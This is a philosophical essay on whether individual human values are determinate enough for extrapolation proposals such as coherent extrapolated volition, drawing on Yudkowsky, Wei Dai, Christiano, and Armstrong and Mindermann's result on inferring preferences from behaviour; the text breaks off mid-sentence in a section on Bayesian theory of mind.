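# Are Human Values Determinate Enough to Extrapolate?

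## What value extrapolation is, and what would make it well defined

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want after a specified improvement in knowledge, thinking and self-control. Some philosophers hold that a person's good consists in something like this. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very powerful machine should act on it rather than on what people ask for. Both views require the improvement to produce definite wants, and it isn't obvious that it would.

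The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) explained the idea with a story in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

Yudkowsky offers several accounts of what went wrong when Fred chose box A. Fred would have been happier opening box B. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "A" was only his guess about which box that was. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. Fred's decision is for A, but his volition is for B. The accounts agree here, which is a large part of why the case feels so easy, but they can disagree in other cases. A man might live more happily with a comforting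 falsehood that he would never choose if he knew it to be false, so what would make him happier differs from what he would choose if informed.

Yudkowsky then gives Fred a harder question about what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from an invented island who has never heard of computers. To answer, he would need years of education and would have to work through moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that copies of Fred in different branches of the quantum many-worlds picture, whose histories split through chance events, would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognise them. But Yudkowsky still thinks today's Fred would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though Fred doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

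Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on those extrapolated wishes of humanity that agree with one another. A reference article on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the later argument took place, distinguishes this plan for an AI from the corresponding theory in ethics, on which "right" refers to whatever extrapolation would yield. The theory belongs to an older family of views on which a person's good is what an ideally informed version of that person would want. The article lists its closest relatives as the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, and the reflective equilibrium of Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Reflective equilibrium is a stable state that someone reaches by adjusting their principles and particular judgments to fit each other. For example, someone who believes in keeping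 every promise, but also thinks it fine to miss a promised lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital, has to revise one of those views. They reach equilibrium when none of their principles and judgments conflict.

### Extrapolation as a function

Yudkowsky pictures an AI that takes in a readout of Fred's brain and its own knowledge of the world, does "something complicated", and produces a statement of Fred's volition. In symbols,

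$$E(s, P) = V$$

where $s$ is the person's present state, $P$ is the idealisation procedure (the specified process of more facts, more time or more argument that turns the present person into the one whose wishes count), and $V$ is a set of values. In the diamond case $s$ contains a desire and a mistaken guess, $P$ amounts to "tell him which box", and $V$ ranks B above A.

For harder cases, it helps to break the function into steps. Let $v_0$ be the values Fred has in his present state. He then meets considerations $c_1, c_2, \dots$ one after another, and each changes his values a little: $v_{n+1} = P(v_n, c_{n+1})$. The result $V$ is the point where the sequence stops changing. The extrapolation is well defined if it yields one answer, or one set of answers, without arbitrary choices by whoever runs it. It can fail to be well defined in four ways.

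1. The facts about Fred do not fix $v_0$. Two different sets of starting values fit everything he does, says and feels, and nothing else about him decides between them.
2. No procedure is privileged. Ten years of reading and ten years of travel both look like improvements, they lead to different values, and nothing makes one of them the right way to improve Fred.
3. The process never settles. One argument moves Fred from loyalty to his kin towards concern for everyone, the next moves him back, and this goes on for as long as the arguments do.
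4. The process settles in different places. Fred meets the same considerations in another order and comes to rest just as firmly, with other values. This is path dependence, and each Fred at rest is an endpoint self, one of the possible versions of him that the procedure could produce.

Extrapolation can still be well defined when one part of it is indeterminate. If the facts leave two readings of Fred's starting values open, but both lead to the same $V$, the ambiguity doesn't affect the result. The same is true of rival procedures wherever they agree. Allowing a *set* of answers also helps. If Fred's reflection can end only in one of three places, then which three they are is a definite fact about him, and whatever all three endpoint selves want has a fair claim to be what Fred would want.

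Values are determinate when the facts about the person fix them, whether or not anyone knows what they are. Ignorance alone is therefore no evidence of indeterminacy. For example, pi has a definite digit even at places nobody has computed. LessWrong's article likewise treats the output of extrapolated volition, for each person at each moment, as a logical constant that the person can only be uncertain about, since nobody can run the computation.

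Yudkowsky blurs this distinction a little by using "spread" for any unpredictability in an extrapolated volition. A 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow counts as spread whether it comes from quantum chance, a cause nobody has measured, or a calculation too long to finish. These may well be equivalent for a machine that has to act tomorrow. But they differ in whether Fred already has an answer, because an unmeasured cause still determines what he will want, while nothing about Fred today determines it if the chance is real.

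Inconsistent values are also different from indeterminate ones. Yudkowsky calls inconsistency "muddle", and his example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain bitterly if he didn't. Both reactions are definite facts about him. Indeterminacy arises only when someone has to repair the contradiction and nothing about the man favours one repair over another. Disagreement between people is also a separate issue, since two people can have fully determinate values and disagree on all of them. They could also agree on everything they had settled without having settled much. In CEV, the question of whether each person's values are determinate comes first, because Yudkowsky counts agreement between volitions only where each is free of muddle and spread.

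### Getting an output is the easy part

Extrapolation is always well defined in a trivial sense. Suppose a laboratory had a perfect simulation of Fred. The staff choose a library, a reading list in a fixed order, what he eats for breakfast, a random seed and ten years of simulated time. The simulation produces one list of values, and it produces the same list if they run it again with the same settings.

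Yudkowsky recognizes this problem and jokes that he could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. The process would have an output, but it wouldn't be Fred's volition, and Yudkowsky thinks Fred would object. A computed answer needs something more to have authority as *Fred's* answer, and it is hard to say what.

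The plant is too easy a case, because the calculation no longer depends on Fred. LessWrong's article gives a harder one. The things that would change a person's mind may include rotating spiral patterns that hack the brain, and a procedure that showed Fred everything that could change his mind would include those spirals. The article proposes that the function also take as input the conditions people would themselves endorse for distinguishing valid arguments from ones that merely change minds.

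This gives authority to the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences or about how those should be revised. In the example of Fred again, he has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. In fact he hates Steve, and the rest is rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Celestial beings are a myth, but Fred would still wish to be free of hatred after learning that, and with less hatred in him he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred already disowns the motive, which is a much better reason than that some procedure removes it.

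It works for Steve because Fred's meta-preference is clear and nothing conflicts with it. But a meta-preference is one more item in $s$, and it can be as vague or as divided as any other. "The conditions that people would endorse" also contains the word "would", so somebody has to specify whether the present Fred or an improved Fred does the endorsing, and what counts as improved. All four failures can then recur one level up. The regress would stop if Fred had a value-clarifying procedure, which is a way of settling what he values that he already follows or is committed to, explicitly or implicitly. If he has exactly one, running it doesn't impose anything on him. If he has several, or only parts of one, whoever runs the extrapolation will have to fill in the rest.

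The authority of extrapolated values could come from outside the person. A comment under the forum post *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* compares value with mathematics, where "X is true" does not mean "I would think that X is true if I were smarter". A smarter self is worth consulting about a theorem because there is a fact about the theorem that the smarter self is more likely to get right. If there are similar truths about value, an improved Fred's judgments are evidence of them, and it matters less whether he was improved in his own style.

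An anti-realist, who denies that there are facts about value independent of anyone's attitudes, can't say this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks anti-realists who still call intuitions correct or mistaken, "Isn't it all, just, what you decide to do?" The answer in LessWrong's article is that what is right depends on the actual mind of the person asking. If a pill made Fred want to kill people, killing would not become right; the altered Fred would want something other than what is right. That seems correct about the pill, but a good argument also alters Fred's brain, so the answer needs a principled way to distinguish changes that reveal his values from changes that replace them. Pills replace values and arguments mostly reveal them, but the effect of a cup of coffee is harder to classify.

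### Six alternatives

The coffee comes from Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a LessWrong post that sets out what might be true about value without choosing between the options. Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what sort of thing value is, as opposed to which things have it. Shortened, the list runs:

1. There are facts about what preferences one should have, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences.
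2. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most beings can find them and feel their pull, but the part of the mind that does so is not in full control. They end up with shared moral values alongside idiosyncratic ones.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn things that aren't yet preferences into preferences. The raw material includes emotions, drives, fuzzy moral intuitions and preferences that run in a circle.
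4. There are no facts of that kind either. All a person can do is think about what they want their future self to prefer until they make up their mind, in a way that depends on their psychology. But each person's reflection converges, so each can reasonably call the preferences they endorse in reflective equilibrium their real values.
5. There are no such facts, and reflection diverges. Where it ends may depend on whether the person drank a cup of coffee before starting, or on the order in which they met the philosophical arguments. Only agents that are already rational can speak of their real values.
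6. There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational.

If either of the first two is true, reflection has a target outside the person. The third, fourth and fifth bear most directly on whether one person's values are determinate.

Dai's brief argument for facts about how to turn drives into preferences is that it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational and none about how to become rational. Such facts might cover what he calls ontological crises, in which someone learns that the world doesn't contain the things their values were about. Fred has one when he finds out that there are no beings of pure energy. If the facts do cover his case, there is a correct answer to what his hope should turn into. The argument is suggestive but not strong, because there can be a standard for the finished state without a standard for how to reach it. For example, logic can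 show that three of a person's beliefs can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't help them choose which to drop.

A reader under the post asked how this differs from the view that each person's reflection merely converges. The reply was that if there are facts about the translation, some ways of reflecting are wrong, so a person could reach a stable equilibrium and still have "wrong values for them". If reflection merely converges, a person who reaches a stable equilibrium can't be wrong in this way, because there is no further fact about what their values should be.

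Fred's reflection might, however, converge reliably on one set of values in the library and just as reliably on another during a long sea voyage. Each procedure would pass the convergence test, but Fred would still have two candidates for his real values. Another reader interpreted the fourth alternative this way, as the claim that some set of processes can produce consistent preferences but nobody can show which process is best. For Fred to have one set of real values, reflection would have to converge on the same values across all the procedures he has reason to accept, which is a demanding condition. In a separate comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai writes that finding the right way to deliberate about values seems to need at least a "breakthrough in metaphilosophy", with a result so convincing that everyone comes to agree. His comment is about what nobody yet knows, and it leaves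 open whether there is a right way.

Yudkowsky's own position is not entirely clear. Dai placed him at the third alternative or perhaps the fourth, and was unsure which because he could not tell whether Yudkowsky believes in facts about translation that hold for everyone. A first-person comment under the post accepts this placement, saying "yes 3-4" in Dai's terminology. It reads like Yudkowsky's own reply, but his authorship is unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence of his view. Other readers guessed that he was closer to the fifth. One of them recalled him wanting to extrapolate from many past versions of a person, which would make sense if a single starting point might not give a stable answer.

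One commenter put their view at "4.3". Another thought the third alternative was about right in principle and the fifth described humans today. A fractional answer is partly a joke, but it fits Fred better than a whole number does. His reflection may well reach the same conclusion every time about whether to turn the solar system into paperclips, but a different one each time about what an AI should do instead.

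## What the proposals assume about each person

Proposals for extrapolation need each person's values to be settled to different degrees, because some attempt more than others. An AI that only has to keep the solar system from being turned into paperclips needs to know very little about Fred's values, but one that has to write the successor AI he would want needs to know much more, and his values may not settle all of it. CEV is a good place to start, because Yudkowsky summarized it in one sentence and then explained each clause.

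### The clauses of the formula

The sentence describes what humanity would wish for under a series of improvements. The first is that we "knew more", which covers the case of Fred's diamond. Even this improvement can fail if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this volition muddled. Giving Fred box B overrides his refusal, giving him box A leaves him indignant when he opens it, and he has declined to say which matters more.

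Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with a person who wants to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends the phrase to include thinking smarter, with more neurons if necessary. The person in his example wants the banana throughout, so the extra thought only improves the means. It is harder to say what an extra week of thought does for someone deciding whether to have children.

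The clause "were more the people we wished we were" keeps the killing of Steve out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky thinks everyone would change parts of themselves if they could. He also notes that this clause can make a volition either more or less predictable. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But if someone hasn't decided what kind of person to be, that uncertainty affects hundreds or millions of later decisions. So the clause helps most with people who have already decided who they want to become.

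"Had grown up farther together" requires the AI to model how people influence each other, rather than treating each person as if they made all their decisions alone. Yudkowsky lets it leave out influences not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show, but deciding which influences are worth extrapolating already requires a value judgment. Two further clauses restrict what the AI acts on. It should leave options open where the future course of people's wishes is unpredictable, and where their wishes conflict, it should weigh the strength and clarity of those wishes as well as their number.

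For a single person, the most important clause is "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Only those desires and traits count that the person would want to count. Yudkowsky has the AI settle this early: it works out whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition wants. In the notation $E(s, P) = V$, Fred's present state now helps to choose the procedure as well as supplying the starting values:

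$$V = E(s, g(s))$$

Here $g$ maps Fred to the way he wishes to be extrapolated. If his wishes about this are vague or conflict, $g(s)$ is a set of procedures rather than a single one.

Yudkowsky answers the worry that this is circular. "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier," he writes, but you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. The resulting Fred can then choose a better definition, and so on until the definitions stop changing. Each round uses a standard from an earlier round, so no standard has to define itself. But the programmers supply the first standard, knowing more and thinking faster, and a different first standard could lead to a different final definition.

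The final clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", lets the whole procedure rewrite or replace itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how badly an extrapolation is going, spread, muddle and distance, and calls them ad hoc. If the AI extrapolated a person, Fred, a thousand times, spread would appear as differences between the runs and muddle as inconsistency within a single run. Distance is how far the result lies from present-day Fred, judged by how hard it would be to explain to him and how firm the steps towards it were.

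Fred would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation once he heard it explained. A medium-distance one would become obvious to him in retrospect, but only after a long education, and Yudkowsky places Fred's change of mind about Steve at this distance. Today's Fred would not understand a long-distance extrapolation at all. Yudkowsky thinks only short-distance extrapolation is acceptable between friends, so a friend should accept Fred's answer if he says he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky allows an AI to go further, partly because it could extrapolate more reliably than a friend.

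A volition can be distant without being spread. If all thousand Freds end up with the same incomprehensible enthusiasm, there is a definite fact about where Fred's reflection leads, but it is unclear whether he has any reason to go along with it. Distance still makes spread more likely, because a longer chain of steps could have gone another way at more points.

### The process to be extrapolated

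CEV needs a reason to count a long chain of changes as Fred's own. Yudkowsky approaches this by describing how he deals with moral questions. He doesn't know which arguments would move him, or all the parts of himself that would respond to them. When he discovers a new part, he judges it rather than accepting it blindly. He says this comes down to "chipping away at the question, waiting to be struck by a good idea", and he intends CEV to extrapolate that process.

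This is the closest the 2004 text comes to naming a value-clarifying procedure, and the description is loose. Elsewhere Yudkowsky describes the ideal procedure that the AI approximates. It would insert new knowledge into a mind, have the mind think for a year, or observe its opinions after fifty years of growing up. These instructions specify how long the mind should think but not how it should think. For example, they don't specify whether it should trust a strong intuition over an elegant principle, or give up on a question after ten failures. The person's own habits of thought have to settle such matters.

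Yudkowsky also sees that those habits can't consist of deferring to the extrapolation. Suppose that whenever Fred meets a hard moral question, he adopts whatever his extrapolated self would say. The extrapolated self that the AI models has the same habit, so he waits for a further extrapolated self to answer, and the process never produces an answer. Fred needs another way to work on the question. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that a single moral theory is waiting for everyone to find, and concludes that we will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

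That last remark raises a problem for extrapolation. If Fred will discover his answer, an AI may be able to discover it first. But if he will create it by deciding, the AI can predict the decision only if something about him already fixes how he would decide. Otherwise it can offer a range of decisions he might make, none of which is his yet.

Infants are an extreme case. Yudkowsky doubts that extrapolating the mind of a six-month-old would produce anything like an adult human. He thinks the expectation that infants will grow into human adults comes from genes and parents, not from the infant's own psychology, so a literal extrapolation might produce a strange super-infant. He uses the example to argue against giving each individual a separate extrapolation. But it also shows that a mind can have wants without having a procedure that leads from them to considered values. Adults have more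 of such a procedure because they have practised moral reasoning for years, but that doesn't mean theirs is complete.

Carlsmith (2021) identified the hidden assumption in views that let a person's own attitudes determine the idealisation. Their proponents seem to hope that each person is already carrying out, or committed to, a definite process for working out their values, so that idealisation only has to run it. If so, Fred is unsure of his values only in the way people are unsure of a digit of pi that nobody has computed.

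Carlsmith doubts that people are like this. Hardly anyone has an explicit plan for working out their values, so the plan would have to be implicit in the tangle of processes that make up their thinking. He grants that there is something a given person would do in any fully specified situation. But it doesn't follow that all of those responses carry out one plan, because some may be noise or mistakes. If someone's method of moral reflection varies with the weather or with what they ate for breakfast, an observer who wants to extract a single method has to decide which variations to ignore. The observer could ask the person which version they endorse, but the answer may depend on the same influences. The objection shows that a person can be predictable without having an underlying procedure, though it doesn't prove that people lack one.

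### One outcome or several

Yudkowsky did not promise a single outcome. In 2004 he wanted the programmers to supply only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure good enough to work out what procedure people would prefer to it. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a constitution, or something other than an AI. He admitted that different acceptable starting procedures may lead to different "self-consistent attractors", meaning final procedures that each return themselves as the preferred procedure, or may all lead to much the same place. If there are several acceptable endpoints, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as the result is a nice place to live. He allowed that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect the outcome.

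He repeated the point in an August 2008 comment, writing that he had never said that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome. In his explanation of the name, quoted in LessWrong's entry on CEV, "coherent" means that an AI run on "an extrapolated human" should act only on the coherent parts of the extrapolated volition and, where there are several attractors, keep acceptable options open without choosing between them. It doesn't mean that the volition itself must be coherent.

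*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote, gives three directions for extrapolating a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater self-knowledge with some increase in self-control. Self-control here partly replaces the wish to be a better person, and Arbital acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. The answer matters for Fred, who would spare Steve if the part of him that rejects hatred gained more control, but would become a more patient killer if the part that hates Steve did.

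Arbital also gives the example of a person with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could find out which topping they would pick from all three at once, measure which they would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. With enough intelligence, the helper could also work out what the person would ask for after learning about circular preferences. If the answer varies wildly with how someone explains the idea, Arbital recommends falling back on one of the other methods.

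That is a sensible way to serve pizza, and it doesn't require a hidden correct topping. But the methods can give different answers. The person might choose onions from the three but enjoy mushrooms most, and then what they get depends on which method the helper uses. Letting the person choose avoids this problem, but only if they are present.

Elsewhere Arbital uses an analogy that assumes something more definite about each person. Two imaginary scientists disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million, but both would let a superintelligence settle it using probability theory and a preference for simple explanations. In the same way, people who disagree about morality might agree on an extrapolation before anyone knows its result. The analogy works for the scientists because the electron has a mass, so it works for a person only if their moral questions already have answers.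 Arbital says it is unlikely that all humans embody "the same implicit moral questions", but that still suggests that each person embodies some definite set.

In 2026, people disputed whether "coherent" can apply to one person or only to many. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, used "CEV" for what Putin would want if he no longer had to hold on to power, could learn any fact, and could make himself wiser. A reader objected that one person's result should be called extrapolated volition, and that "coherent" refers to combining the volitions of many people. The reader thought that extrapolation itself resolves any incoherence within a person, because one can point it out to their idealised self and ask how they want to resolve it.

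The reader gave the example of someone who values the feeling of heat in their mouth but doesn't know that spiciness and high temperature are different things. Once they learn this, they could value either one, both or neither. They might ask what they would have valued if they had known earlier, or want several extrapolations run with a percentage weight on each. The reader thinks the choice belongs to that person, not to whoever runs the process.

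Another reader answered by citing Yudkowsky's 2008 comment that incoherence can arise within a single human. Under a reply post, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* (2026), someone else recalled thinking that "coherent" meant coherent with other people's values too, which would rule out personal CEVs. The 2004 text defines coherence as strong agreement between many volitions, which supports the objector's use of the word. But it also requires those volitions to be free of spread and muddle, so the difficulty exists within one person, whatever it is called. Returning the choice about heat to that person is respectful, but it produces a definite answer only if something about them determines how they would choose.

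In the discussion under the reply post, one commenter described a similar case, a person who dislikes beer and feels no social pressure to drink it. If they drank it until they liked it, they would be glad they had, but they wouldn't miss it if they never started. The commenter concluded that there are two stable outcomes and that which one occurs depends on the person's history. Another commenter replied that the order of experiences matters mostly because people fail to think things through. An ideal reasoner would reinterpret early lessons in light of later ones, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives no special weight to what came first.

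The reply is right about beliefs. Two ideal reasoners who start with the same probabilities and see the same evidence end with the same probabilities, whatever order they see it in. But drinking beer can change a person's taste for it as well as provide evidence about that taste, and Bayes' rule covers the change only if tastes are really beliefs. The commenter who replied thinks they largely are. But when asked how to tell a person's ultimate values from their instrumental ones, the commenter didn't know, and wasn't sure the question is well formed once all practical limits are gone.

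### Specifying the reflection from outside

In 2012, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method that avoids having to find a person's own procedure. It formalises indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a process for working out its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano specifies one person mathematically, by how they respond to inputs, and places them in a simulated environment with ample time and computing power to think. The AI's goal is whatever goal this simulated person eventually writes down.

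Here $P$ is part of the specification, so nobody has to find it inside the person. Once the person and the environment are fixed, $E(s, P)$ has a value. This is the laboratory's simulation of Fred with much better facilities, which Fred can use however he likes, for example to study for a century or to design a better way to reflect.

The arbitrary choice is now which environment to put Fred in. If he would write down one goal after a century alone and another after a century with simulated friends, both specifications are mathematically precise and neither is more his. CEV is meant to leave such choices to Fred's own wishes, whereas in Christiano's approach the designer makes them explicitly and in advance. This lets everyone see what the designer chose, but it doesn't make the result Fred's own.

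### Three strengths of the assumption

Let $\mathcal{P}_s$ be the set of procedures that a person in state $s$ already follows or is committed to. The assumption behind extrapolation then has three versions, which differ in strength.

1. **Strong:** $\mathcal{P}_s$ has exactly one member. The person has one procedure, and it settles everything that matters to the outcome, including the order in which they meet the arguments.
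2. **Middle:** $\mathcal{P}_s$ has several members, but they agree in the end, so $E(s, P)$ is the same for every $P$ in the set.
3. **Weak:** the procedures end with different values, but there are some outcomes that all of those values reject.

The strong form implies the middle form, and the middle form implies the weak form as long as the final values rule anything out. The weak form might hold for Fred because he would reject the paperclips whether he reflected in a library or at sea, even if he ended up with a different religion in each case.

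The theory that "right" means whatever a person's extrapolation would yield needs at least the middle form to give every moral question an answer. If only the weak form holds, "right" has a definite meaning for that person on some questions but not others. The strong form is stated most openly in a comment under Habryka's post, which proposes using neuroscience to identify the existing "human decision procedure" and then extrapolating it. This procedure is supposed to be a common template that genes, culture and life events fill out differently in each person. The proposal would leave programmers little to decide, but only if such a procedure exists.

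Habryka's argument assumes much less about each person. He argues that most people, including bad ones, would after reflection want a world full of flourishing beings, and that this is better than a future empty of value. The argument holds even if Putin has many possible endpoint selves, as long as nearly all of them want something like this. Another commenter describes how this could fail for someone consumed by hatred of a man called Bob. He might recognise the hatred as a dysfunctional loop and be happy to lose it, or he might realise that reflection could lead him to spare Bob, and so reflect in a way that locks the hatred in. If both outcomes are possible for the same man, his endpoint selves could disagree about what should happen to Bob, and even the weaker assumption fails on that question.

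Christiano's formalisation produces an output even if none of the three holds. But for that output to have any authority over Fred, something like the weak form must hold across the environments a designer might reasonably have chosen. Otherwise, the designer's choice of environment could determine whether Fred's goal is one he would recoil from.

### Whether CEV's safeguards are enough

CEV also appears to need only the weak form. Yudkowsky wants the AI to provide emergency first aid to civilisation and leave the rest to us. He says that CEV extrapolates a range of possibilities and that a definite answer may not exist even in principle. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI must leave the problem open and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. If human volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the project has to fail visibly and safely.

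He adds that uncertain or distant volitions should have more power to stop things than to start them. If our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of treasuring cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. This rule would suit a person for whom only the weak form holds. But later in the same text he decides that his rules about coherence and influence belong to a pleasant world that CEV might create, and that they may or may not appear in the initial dynamic, so this protection is not guaranteed.

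The safeguards that depend on spread have a deeper problem, which is that the AI can measure spread only across the possibilities it considers. In the case where Fred's reflection converges on one set of values in the library and on another at sea, an AI that models only the library finds no spread, so it acts with confidence and nothing visibly fails. An AI that gives each setting an equal number of runs finds an even split and can tell that it should stop, even though the facts about Fred are the same.

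If the strong form were true, Fred's own procedure would determine which possibilities to compare. Without such a procedure, the programmers have to choose them. If they choose a very wide range and some wish survives throughout it, they have good evidence that the weak form holds for that wish. But a range that includes every possible influence also includes the spiral patterns that hack the brain, and then perhaps no wish survives. So the programmers have to draw a line somewhere between the library and the spirals. CEV can work without Fred having a single procedure, but only if the result doesn't depend much on where a sensible programmer draws that line.

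Being able to predict what a population would want doesn't mean its members have settled values. Yudkowsky suggests that a population's volition might be predictable where an individual's isn't, and imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. Suppose a billion people each have an independent 80% chance of ending their reflection in favour of a proposal. The share in favour will almost certainly lie within a hundredth of a percentage point of 80%, but none of them has a settled view for the AI to respect, and by Yudkowsky's definition they haven't cohered. The chances also may not be independent. If everyone's reflection passes through the same simulated library, the choice of library could shift all their chances in the same direction.

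As a further check on the result, Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. He would also allow a limited search for a definition that gives a coherent answer, such as trying a second order of evaluation if the first fails, but not a search through every possible order. Arbital also warns against repeated attempts, because if a project needed a dozen, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. These precautions could catch a horrifying result or a definition that someone has tuned until it passes. They are much less likely to catch an arbitrary result, because a judge who would approve either of Fred's two futures will approve whichever one the AI presents.

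Letting the extrapolated Fred rewrite the procedure has the same limitation, because he may write a successor that relies on the kind of reflection that shaped him. If he was extrapolated through the library, he may decide that study is the proper way to reflect and base the successor on it, whereas if he was extrapolated through the voyage, he may base it on experience.

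## Reading the starting values: do a person's choices fix what they want?

Before anyone can extrapolate Fred's values, they have to find out what he values now ($v_0$, the starting point of the sequence). The obvious evidence is what he does. If he takes cake over salad at a lunch counter, he presumably prefers cake, though people also take things by mistake, from habit, or against their own resolutions. To infer a preference from a choice, an observer therefore needs some view of how reliably the person chooses what they prefer.

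Machine-learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a specified reward. Most methods assume that people pick the best option, or that they usually do and sometimes err at random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is.

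### Planners and rewards

Their model splits a person into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation, and higher numbers mean that the person wants it more. A planner $p$ turns the reward function into behaviour, so all of the person's skill, bias and clumsiness belongs to the planner. The person's policy $\pi$ is the complete list of what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward together explain the person if

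$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose Fred takes the cake. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Fred takes | What an AI should give him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake | Salad |
| Indifferent: picks cake whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either, since he wants neither |

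If Fred picks cake at lunch, he might like cake and choose rationally, or he might hate cake and be anti-rational, reliably picking the worst thing on the counter. The second explanation is ridiculous, but it predicts the same choice. Watching him for longer doesn't help, because an observer can extend either explanation to fit everything he would ever do. Asking him doesn't help either, because saying "I like cake" is another action that both explanations can predict.

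Every possible reward function fits Fred's behaviour when combined with some planner, because one possible planner outputs what Fred does regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever an AI does on Fred's behalf, it does at least half as badly as the worst possible case under some reward function.

Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The main result of the paper is that this doesn't work here. It measures the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any pair that explains Fred, including the simplest one. Running its planner on its reward gives $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into each of the strange pairs. For the indifferent pair, the code says "do $\pi$ whatever the reward" and sets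 the reward to zero. For the rational pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever Fred does and 0 to everything else, so that even knocking over his drink counts as a perfect success. The anti-rational pair is the same with two minus signs. Writing $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair $(p, R)$ that explains Fred, where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. The same bound applies to the other two, so all three are about as simple as an explanation of Fred can be.

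The explanation most people would accept is probably more complicated. It would have to include that Fred likes cake, wants to lose weight, and has less self-control when he is tired. It would also have to specify how strong each of his biases is and where a bias ends and a taste begins, which a list of his actions doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that this explanation is more complicated, and they label the claim a conjecture. They also admit that there is no agreed test for a reasonable programming language. But one part of their result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Whatever the sensible explanation of Fred is, reversing the sign of both its planner and its reward gives another that fits equally well and is about equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Fred wants from its exact opposite.

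A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares inferring a person's preferences from their choices with choosing between theories in physics. No data can distinguish general relativity from a rival that makes exactly the same predictions, and an engineer can use either one. With preferences, the choice of theory does matter, because an AI that believes Fred hates cake will take it away from him.

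This makes Fred's values indeterminate only if his behaviour is the only relevant fact about him. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where other facts matter. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing and has judged from his confidence that he has the tens. These two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. But someone who could see whether Alice based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner would know what she wanted.

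So Alice may have definite preferences even where her actions don't reveal them. To find them, the observer has to know which process in her brain is an estimate of her chances and which is a desire. This is easy in a computer program with labelled variables but much harder in a brain, which has no labels and may have several systems that assign value.

### Adding assumptions about psychology

People infer each other's preferences every day, so they must be relying on something besides behaviour and simplicity. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes one way a machine could do the same, called Bayesian theory of mind. The machine starts with probabilities for what a person wants and believes, and updates them on what the person does. For example, Ben might take a can of anchovies from a shop shelf because he wants anchovies, or because he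 wants tuna and has misread the label. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he probably made a mistake.

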